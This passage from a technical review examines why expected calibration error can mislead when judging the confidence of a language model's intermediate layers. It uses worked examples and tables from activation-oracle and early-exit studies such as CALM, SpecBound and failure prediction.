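Errors in different groups of questions can also cancel. Suppose a layer has a confidence of 0.75 on every question, but is right on 90 per cent of the English questions and 60 per cent of the Hindi ones. If half the questions are in each language, its ECE is zero, although its confidence is 15 percentage points too low for English and 15 too high for Hindi. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes measures designed to prevent this cancellation. Computing ECE separately for each language would also reveal the problem, but each estimate would use fewer predictions and so have a larger upward bias.

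Most importantly, ECE doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The constant and varied layers both have an exact ECE of zero, but their AUROCs are 0.50 and 0.71. Replacing all of any layer's confidences with its average accuracy would also give an exact ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.50.

A method with lower calibration error can be less useful in practice. Subramani and colleagues report that, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, kernel regression had a lower smooth ECE than the random forest (0.027 against 0.041). But with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong command, kernel regression scored 0 points per command and the random forest scored 0.071.

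### Calibrating an uninformative score

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes a real case close to the constant layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions, in plain text, about the hidden states of another model. In the paper's experiments, each model under study had learned to hint at one of 20 secret words without ever naming it. The oracle received hidden states from one of that model's layers and had to name the word. The experiments used 100 prompts per word and three ways of asking the oracle, so each of the four oracles produced 6,000 answers for every measure of confidence.

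The least informative of their five main measures was a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote when asked how confident it was. This number was high almost every time. The most informative was forced choice, in which the oracle scored all 20 words and its confidence was the probability of the top one. Torrielli and colleagues corrected the scores with temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration, a relative of Platt scaling with one more parameter. They fitted each correction on a random half of the answers and measured ECE on the other half:

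| Oracle | Written number: ECE uncorrected | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | AUROC | Forced choice: ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.579 | 0.241 | 0.009 | 0.516 | 0.016 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.744 | 0.403 | 0.017 | 0.404 | 0.024 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.789 | 0.455 | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.019 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.566 | 0.230 | 0.009 | 0.531 | 0.012 | 0.959 |

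After Platt scaling, the written number has a lower ECE than forced choice on every oracle, although it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Only AUROC still shows which score is useful. The written number's small advantage in ECE may be the same effect as in the constant-layer example, since a nearly constant score fills only one bin.

Torrielli and colleagues write that all four corrections brought the ECE of almost every method close to zero. Their tables support this for Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration, which left the written number with an ECE between 0.007 and 0.017, but temperature scaling left it between 0.230 and 0.455. One reason is that temperature scaling cannot lower a two-way confidence from above 0.5 to below it. On Gemma-2-9B, where the oracle wrote "100" essentially every time, the remaining error implies a scaled confidence of about 0.67,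 which is still above 0.5. No finite temperature is best for a score like this, so the fit may have stopped at an upper limit on T.

The other three corrections succeeded because they could learn the average accuracy from the labels. This is visible in a harder test, where Torrielli and colleagues fitted the corrections on ten of the secret words and tested them on the other ten. These three corrections then left the written number with an ECE between 0.028 and 0.219.

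The results for Gemma-2-9B show where the error comes from. With a confidence of 1, an uncorrected ECE of 0.852 means an accuracy of 0.148 on the ten test words. The accuracy over all 20 words was 0.217, so it must have been about 0.286 on the ten words used for fitting. The two halves differ by 0.138, and the ECE after Platt scaling was 0.139. The correction had in effect replaced every "100" with the accuracy on the first ten words, and the other ten were harder. Forced choice held up better, with an ECE between 0.016 and 0.097. (The words were divided only once, so another division could give quite different numbers.)

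### Predicting, containing and using

People can take a low ECE as support for three claims: that the layer's confidence predicts correctness, that the layer contains information about correctness, and that the model uses this information. ECE measured after fitting the temperature is relevant only to the first.

When every answer gets the same confidence, a low expected calibration error (ECE) on the test set means that this confidence predicts what fraction of answers to similar questions will be right, but not which ones.

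ECE after fitting can't establish that the layer contains information about correctness, because all of that information may have come from the labels used to fit the temperature. For instance, a very high temperature would lower ECE at Phi-2's layer 20 to about 0.04 without adding any information to the layer.

Better evidence would be an AUROC clearly above 0.5 on questions left out of the fit, or a classifier that predicts correctness from the layer's hidden state. Such a classifier needs to be compared with one given only the question's subject and length, because it may have learned only that algebra questions are hard, which isn't information about the particular answer.

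A layer can also contain information that only some read-outs recover. When Torrielli and colleagues replaced the written number with the probability that the oracle gave to the label "very high", AUROC on Qwen3.6-27B rose from 0.404 to 0.778. They also cite two studies of ordinary language models. Yuan and colleagues found that a linear classifier on the hidden states predicted whether an answer was correct, while the model's written confidence gave almost no information about correctness. Miao and Ungar found that the directions for written confidence and correctness were almost unrelated. A poor AUROC for top-one confidence is therefore weak evidence that a layer has no information about its errors.

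Fitting a temperature doesn't change the forward pass, so it can't show whether the model uses the information in an intermediate layer. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the hidden state. For example, they could find a direction in layer 20 that predicts correctness, erase it, and measure whether the final answer or its confidence changes more than after erasing a random direction.

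Some existing experiments come close to showing that later layers depend on the confidence a researcher reads at layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues' work on entropy neurons is good evidence that the model regulates its final confidence, but not of this dependence. Belrose and colleagues changed the model's output by erasing directions, but they chose those directions for their effect on predicted tokens, not for their relation to correctness. In their paper's title, Yuan and colleagues describe the error signal they found as "diagnostic, not causal", which would mean that an outside classifier can detect the errors even though the signal doesn't affect what the model does.

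### What to report beside ECE

A third imaginary layer helps to show what other measures add. It gives the same answers as the varied layer, but each of its confidences is halfway between the varied layer's and 1, so they run from 0.775 to 0.975. These are the exact values for all three, without sampling noise:

| Layer | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE | NLL | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
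| Constant | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| Varied | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.504 | 0.168 | 0.71 |
| Overconfident | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.566 | 0.188 | 0.71 |

Accuracy belongs in any table of ECE values because a layer that only guesses can be perfectly calibrated. The signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, shows whether a layer is overconfident or underconfident on average, which ECE does not. When the gap's absolute value is much smaller than ECE, some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, and a single temperature is unlikely to fix them all.

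In symbols, the Brier score is

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

The constant and overconfident layers have almost the same Brier score, for opposite reasons. Splitting the score makes this clear. With a for the overall accuracy, and if all the predictions in a bin have the same confidence,

Brier = Σ_m (n_m / n) (conf(B_m) − acc(B_m))² − Σ_m (n_m / n) (acc(B_m) − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first sum is the calibration error, in squared form. The second measures separation, meaning how far the accuracy of each bin lies from the overall accuracy, and more separation lowers the score. The last term depends only on how often the layer is right. For the three layers, the formula gives:

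| Layer | Calibration error | Separation | a(1 − a) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Varied | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.1875 | 0.1675 |
| Overconfident | 0.0206 | 0.0200 | 0.1875 | 0.1881 |

The overconfident layer would be the better one to keep, because a correction could remove its calibration error and make it as good as the varied layer. No correction based on confidence alone could give the constant layer any separation. With real data, the calibration term has the same upward bias as ECE, so the amount expected by chance must be subtracted from it too.

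AUROC also measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and it needs no bins. With more than two options, NLL also depends on the probabilities of lower-ranked candidates, which ECE ignores. If the fitted temperature raises NLL on the test set, the calibration set was probably too small or too different from the test data.

A study should also state how it computed ECE, because researchers use the term for different formulas. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a version that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If that version doesn't then take a square root, a layer that is overconfident by 0.1 everywhere has an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.1 under the usual formula.

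All of these measures are most informative when reported both before and after fitting. The values before fitting describe the layer's own confidence, and those after fitting describe that confidence together with what the labels added. The fall in test NLL also measures miscalibration. Berta and colleagues explain that a model's NLL minus the lowest NLL that any correction of its probabilities could reach is an exact calibration error, measured in KL divergence. A temperature is one such correction, so on average the fall in test NLL can't exceed that error. In the worked example with a logit gap of 3, NLL fell from 0.949 to 0.611, and the difference of 0.338 is the whole calibration error. If Platt scaling or isotonic regression lowers a real layer's test NLL much further than the temperature did, a single temperature can't correct all of the layer's miscalibration.

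## Using layer confidence to stop computation early

A transformer normally runs every layer for every token, however easy the token is to predict. Early exit avoids some of this work. Given a threshold τ, the model stops at

exit layer = the first l with c_l ≥ τ, or the last layer if there is none

and outputs that layer's top candidate. A 32-layer model that stops at layer 8 skips three quarters of its layers.

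Calibration seemed the obvious way to improve this rule, because it would let a user derive the threshold from an acceptable error rate and apply it at every layer. Overconfidence in a layer makes computation stop too soon, while underconfidence makes it run longer than necessary. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, Phi-2 would stop by layer 22 on most MMLU science questions, with answers no better than guesses.

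Even if every layer is perfectly calibrated on the full set of inputs, a later layer can be overconfident on the inputs that reach it, because others have already exited. Suppose layer 12 has a confidence of 0.9 on 100 questions and would be right on 90 of them. If 60 of those questions exit at layer 8, and layer 12 would have been right on 57 of them, then it is right on only 33 of the remaining 40, or 82.5 per cent. A temperature fitted to all the calibration questions doesn't correct for this.

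### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced CALM, an early method for generated text that doesn't need calibrated probabilities. CALM chooses the confidence threshold for stopping early by comparing early-exit outputs with the full model's outputs. Schuster and colleagues used a version of T5 with eight decoder layers. T5 is a language model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They trained every decoder layer to predict the next token, with more weight on the higher layers, so the early layers had a training signal that ordinary language models lack.

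Exiting early is more complicated when a model generates text than when it gives a single answer, because later tokens attend to the hidden states of earlier tokens at every layer, and an early exit leaves some of those states uncomputed. CALM copies the state from the exit layer into the layers above. To test the effect of copying alone, Schuster and colleagues stopped computing each token at the first layer whose top prediction matched the final layer's. The model then used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its news summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. This rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the final layer's prediction, but the result shows how much computation a good confidence measure could save.

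CALM's guarantee concerns the dissimilarity D between the early-exit text and the full model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a tolerance δ and a risk ε that the user chooses,

P(E[D(Y_early, Y_full)] ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

The expectation is an average over new prompts, and the outer probability refers to the random choice of calibration prompts. To find a threshold, one starts near 1 and works downwards in small steps. At each step, one runs both versions on n calibration prompts, takes their average dissimilarity Ê, and computes

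p = exp(−2n × max(0, δ − Ê)²)

The search continues while p ≤ ε and returns the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the full model runs every time. With 1,000 prompts, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a threshold passes only if Ê is at most 0.061. Schuster and colleagues used a somewhat tighter bound. The prompts need no labels, but new prompts must resemble them. An individual output can still differ from the full model's by far more than δ.

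The validity of the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the confidence measure. A poor measure only forces a stricter threshold and saves less time. The best of the three measures that Schuster and colleagues tried was the gap between the two largest probabilities, which differs from top-one confidence. It gave these results:

| Task | Layers used at δ = 0.1 | Speedup | Layers used at δ = 0.25 | Speedup |
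|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 5.73 of 8 | 1.41× | 2.62 of 8 | 2.57× |
| Translating English to French | 3.35 of 8 | 2.01× | 1.76 of 8 | 2.83× |
| Answering questions from a passage | 1.65 of 8 | 1.63× | 1.03 of 8 | 1.88× |

Another measure, the similarity between the hidden states of successive layers, saved nothing on summaries at δ = 0.1. Checking confidence also adds computation, because each check multiplies a hidden state by the whole unembedding matrix. On summaries at δ = 0.1, using the top-two gap more than doubled the decoder's total arithmetic, although generation was faster.

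### A temperature schedule for drafting tokens

SpecBound, the method of Wen and Feng, does use temperature. It is a form of speculative decoding, in which a cheap process drafts several tokens and the full model then checks them together. The drafts come from the model's own early layers, through a trained head at each layer. Each layer's logits are divided by

T_l = 1 + α(1 − l/L)

where L is the number of layers and α is 0.2. A token exits once its top-one confidence reaches 0.55. Drafting stops after eight tokens, or as soon as a token reaches layer 10 without exiting. The remaining layers then process all the drafted tokens in parallel, and the model keeps them up to the first one that the full model would not have chosen. A confident mistake at an early layer therefore costs time but never changes the output.

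Their formula for the speedup shows how much time is at stake. If the full model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and each round drafts w tokens to depth d,

speedup = L a(1 − a^w) / ((1 − a)(wd + L − d))

For a 32-layer model with w = 8 and d = 10, the speedup is 1.61 at a = 0.9 and 1.04 at a = 0.8. Real speedups can be higher, because many tokens exit before layer 10 and the check can produce an extra token.

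Wen and Feng measured these overall speedups on a mixture of tasks, relative to ordinary generation. Medusa, which drafts with extra heads on the last layer, was the fastest of the other methods they tested:

| Model | SpecBound | Medusa |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 2.15× | 1.71× |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.16× | 1.81× |
| CodeLlama-7B | 1.93× | 1.70× |
| CodeLlama-13B | 2.33× | 1.81× |

The highest figure depends heavily on one task, answering questions from retrieved documents, where the speedup was 3.25. That model's average speedup on the other five tasks was 2.14. Medusa was faster on maths and multi-turn conversation with both Vicuna models.

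It is unclear how much the temperature contributes. Removing the temperature schedule lowered the speedup, but Wen and Feng plot the drop without giving a figure for it, and say that removing the depth limit hurt the most. They found that a small α worked best, since a large one blocked too many correct exits. A higher temperature makes exits harder, much as a higher threshold does. They don't mention choosing a new threshold for the version without the schedule, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of temperature from that of a stricter exit rule.

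The slope of the temperature schedule can hardly matter in this setting, because drafting never goes beyond layer 10. In a 32-layer model, the temperature falls only from 1.19 to 1.14 over those layers, so a constant temperature of about 1.17 would have nearly the same effect.

Temperature differs from a stricter threshold in one respect, because its effect depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens. If the top token has a probability of 0.60 and one other token has the remaining 0.40, a temperature of 1.19 lowers the confidence to 0.58, and the token still exits. If the 0.40 is instead spread evenly over 32,000 tokens, the confidence falls to 0.21. The schedule therefore mainly blocks exits when many unlikely tokens share the remaining probability.

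Wen and Feng set α by hand, looking for the value that gave the fastest generation. They didn't fit the temperatures by NLL, and they don't report ECE. Their results concern speed, so the layers may be no better calibrated than before, although the subtitle mentions "layer-wise confidence calibration".

### When low confidence wastes computation

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kubaty and colleagues challenged the assumption that better calibration makes early exit work better. Their main example is an input that no layer can classify correctly. A calibrated network has low confidence at every exit, so the input passes through all the layers and is still misclassified, when stopping at the first exit would have saved computation.

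Suppose a 32-layer network has an exit at layer 8. Of 100 images, the network classifies 60 correctly and confidently at layer 8, gets another 25 right only at layer 32, and never gets the other 15 right. If its confidence at layer 8 is low for the remaining 40 images, they continue to layer 32, and the 100 images use 60 × 8 + 40 × 32 = 1,760 layers in total. Stopping the 15 images it never gets right at layer 8 would reduce the total to 1,400, saving 20 per cent with no loss of accuracy. Confidence alone can't identify those 15, because the 25 images that need more layers may have the same low confidence.

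Kubaty and colleagues also examine what calibration can achieve in theory. If every exit gave each answer its true probability given the input, all the exits would make identical predictions, and only the one that needs the least computation would be worth keeping. If later exits improve on earlier ones, the exits can't all be calibrated in this strong sense, but they can still have calibrated top-one confidence, which is what ECE measures.

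This weaker property puts no limit on the expected log-loss, the NLL averaged over the true probabilities. Suppose three classes have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for some input, and the exit reports exactly those. Its expected log-loss is 0.90. Now let the exit keep 0.6 for the first class but report 0.001 for the second and 0.399 for the third. Its top-one confidence is still right 60 per cent of the time, but the loss is

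−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.001 − 0.1 ln 0.399 = 2.47

The loss is 4.54 when the second class has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The construction needs at least three classes, because with only two classes the top probability determines the other.

This result matters less for early exit than it may seem, since the network outputs only its top answer. If we count errors instead of log-loss, calibration does fix the error rate. Predictions with confidence c are wrong with probability 1 − c, and Kubaty and colleagues show that the best possible predictor would improve on them by

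(its average accuracy on the same inputs) − c

The more serious problem for the exit rule is that confidence doesn't show how much more computation would help. A calibrated exit might have a confidence of 0.6 on two groups of inputs, even though the best possible predictor would be right 95 per cent of the time on one group and 60 per cent on the other. More computation might help a great deal with the first group and can't help with the second, but a confidence threshold leads to the same decision for both.

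Their remedy is to predict a different outcome. For exit m, the target is

s_m = 1 if exit m is right, or if exit m and all later exits are wrong

s_m = 0 if exit m is wrong but some later exit is right

The early-exit failure prediction (EEFP) score is the AUROC of an exit's confidence for this target. It is the probability that a random input on which the network should stop has higher confidence than a random input on which it should continue. Ordinary AUROC would count inputs that neither this exit nor any later one gets right as wrong answers, so low confidence on them would raise the score. The target doesn't distinguish a right answer at the next exit from one that comes only at the last, a limitation Kubaty and colleagues acknowledge.

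### Results on image classifiers

Kubaty and colleagues trained a small network at each exit to predict s_m from held-out labelled images. Its inputs are the five largest probabilities at that exit and the probabilities of the same classes at earlier exits. They compared this correction with a temperature fitted to each exit by minimising NLL. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the network may use a quarter, half or three quarters of the full computation, and ECE and EEFP averaged over exits. MSDNet is an image network designed for early exit, and CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in 100 classes.

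| Network and images | Confidence used | 25% | 50% | 75% | ECE | EEFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | uncorrected | 71.38 | 75.01 | 75.48 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| | temperature scaling | 71.92 | 75.30 | 75.46 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| | failure prediction | 73.27 | 75.66 | 75.58 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | uncorrected | 39.67 | 71.03 | 80.19 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| | temperature scaling | 39.40 | 72.04 | 80.34 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
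| | failure prediction | 40.18 | 72.45 | 80.41 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | uncorrected | 33.99 | 62.16 | 76.88 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| | temperature scaling | 33.70 | 62.99 | 77.49 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| | failure prediction | 34.50 | 63.46 | 77.57 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. It raised accuracy by up to one percentage point in six of the nine comparisons and lowered it slightly in the other three. Failure prediction had the highest accuracy in all nine. Its high expected calibration error isn't a defect, because its score estimates whether to stop, not whether the answer is right, so an image that the model would misclassify even with more computation should get a score near 1.

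Kubaty and colleagues then deliberately miscalibrated MSDNet by multiplying the fitted temperatures at its intermediate exits by 0.3. The resulting overconfident network was more accurate than the calibrated one for the same computation, despite a much higher ECE.

The way they set thresholds helps to explain these results. For each budget, they gave every exit its own threshold, chosen so that a fixed share of images would leave there. Only the ranking of images by confidence then matters at each exit, and temperature can change that ranking only when there are more than two classes. The test therefore didn't measure the main benefit people expect from calibration, which is a common threshold with the same meaning at every layer. The overconfident network may have done better because a low temperature ranks images mostly by the top class's lead over the runner-up. CALM's most successful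 measure was also based on that lead.

Their results on unfamiliar images fit this explanation. They fitted temperatures on photographs and tested them on five other kinds of picture, such as clip art, paintings and sketches. Temperature scaling at least doubled ECE on all five (the paper reports a decrease in its text but increases in its table). Accuracy still rose in 12 of the 15 comparisons with the uncorrected network, mostly by a small amount.

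A further control suggests that better estimates of correctness do help. Kubaty and colleagues trained the same small correction network on a ResNet-34 to predict only whether the current exit was right. This version was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, and achieved 37 to 67 per cent of the accuracy gain from failure prediction, depending on the budget. The rest of the gain came from taking the later exits into account.

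### Exiting on estimated accuracy

Calibration has a clearer benefit when a user wants to choose one threshold in advance. In *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024) build a reliability diagram for each layer from held-out images. For each new image, they look up the accuracy of the bin that contains its confidence, which amounts to histogram binning at every exit. The network exits if this accuracy reaches the target δ. For example, if layer 3's predictions with 0.9 confidence were right only 70 per cent of the time on the held-out images, a new image with that confidence continues past layer 3 when the target is 0.73.

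With a target accuracy of 0.73 on CIFAR-100, a version of the method that smooths the bin accuracies gave 73.97 per cent accuracy on a large MSDNet, using 3.02 of its eight layers on average. A plain confidence threshold of 0.73 missed the target, giving 72.72 per cent with 2.43 layers. The new rule therefore controlled accuracy better, but it used about a quarter more layers, so these figures alone don't establish a better trade-off between accuracy and computation.

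Fitting a temperature to each layer also improved on the plain threshold, though Mofakhami and colleagues found it slightly less effective than their own rule. Combining the two changed little at this target, giving 73.93 per cent accuracy with an average of 2.98 layers. Their diagrams appear to include all the held-out images at every layer, not only those that would reach it, so the target isn't strictly guaranteed.

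In an image transformer whose early layers were underconfident, a plain threshold gave higher accuracy but used more computation, and the two rules had almost the same trade-off between accuracy and computation. A user who can try many thresholds and keep the best may therefore gain little from calibration. Calibration helps most when the threshold has to correspond to a known accuracy from the start.

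### What carries over to language models

Of these four methods, only CALM and SpecBound have results on language models, and neither was tested with a temperature fitted by minimizing NLL. Mofakhami and colleagues tested only image networks, as did Kubaty and colleagues, though the latter suggest that their ideas could apply to language models. Zhou and colleagues borrowed their method of reading intermediate layers from early exit, but their models still run every layer.

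Phi-2's results on the MMLU science questions suggest that hopeless inputs could matter for language models too. Stopping at layer 26 on every question would lower accuracy by only one percentage point. But with a well-fitted temperature, average confidence at that layer would be about 0.44, and few questions would pass a threshold of 0.9. The model would run its last five layers on most questions for almost no gain in accuracy. Without temperature scaling, confidence is much higher and the model would stop early on more questions. Temperature scaling would therefore make the confidence more accurate here but save less computation, unless the user also lowered the threshold.

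The objection does not apply when the target is agreement with the full model, as in SpecBound. The final layer always agrees with itself, so running all the layers meets this target for every token, and s_m indicates only whether the early layer agrees with the final one. Low confidence in agreement is therefore a good reason to continue.

Agreement can be too strict a target for open-ended text, where several continuations may be equally good. Schuster and colleagues give the example of "the concert was wonderful and long", which means the same with the adjectives swapped. They therefore also offer a guarantee that limits how much worse the early-exit text may be than the full model's text when both are scored against reference texts. With a tolerance of 0.05, their summarising model used an average of 1.73 of its eight layers and ran 3.53 times as fast. This second guarantee requires reference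 texts for the calibration prompts.

A direct test of temperature scaling would be to fit one temperature per layer of a model such as Phi-2 and compare accuracy at equal computation before and after fitting. The test would need to cover both a single threshold shared by all layers and a separate threshold tuned for each layer, since the image results suggest that the benefit depends on which is used.
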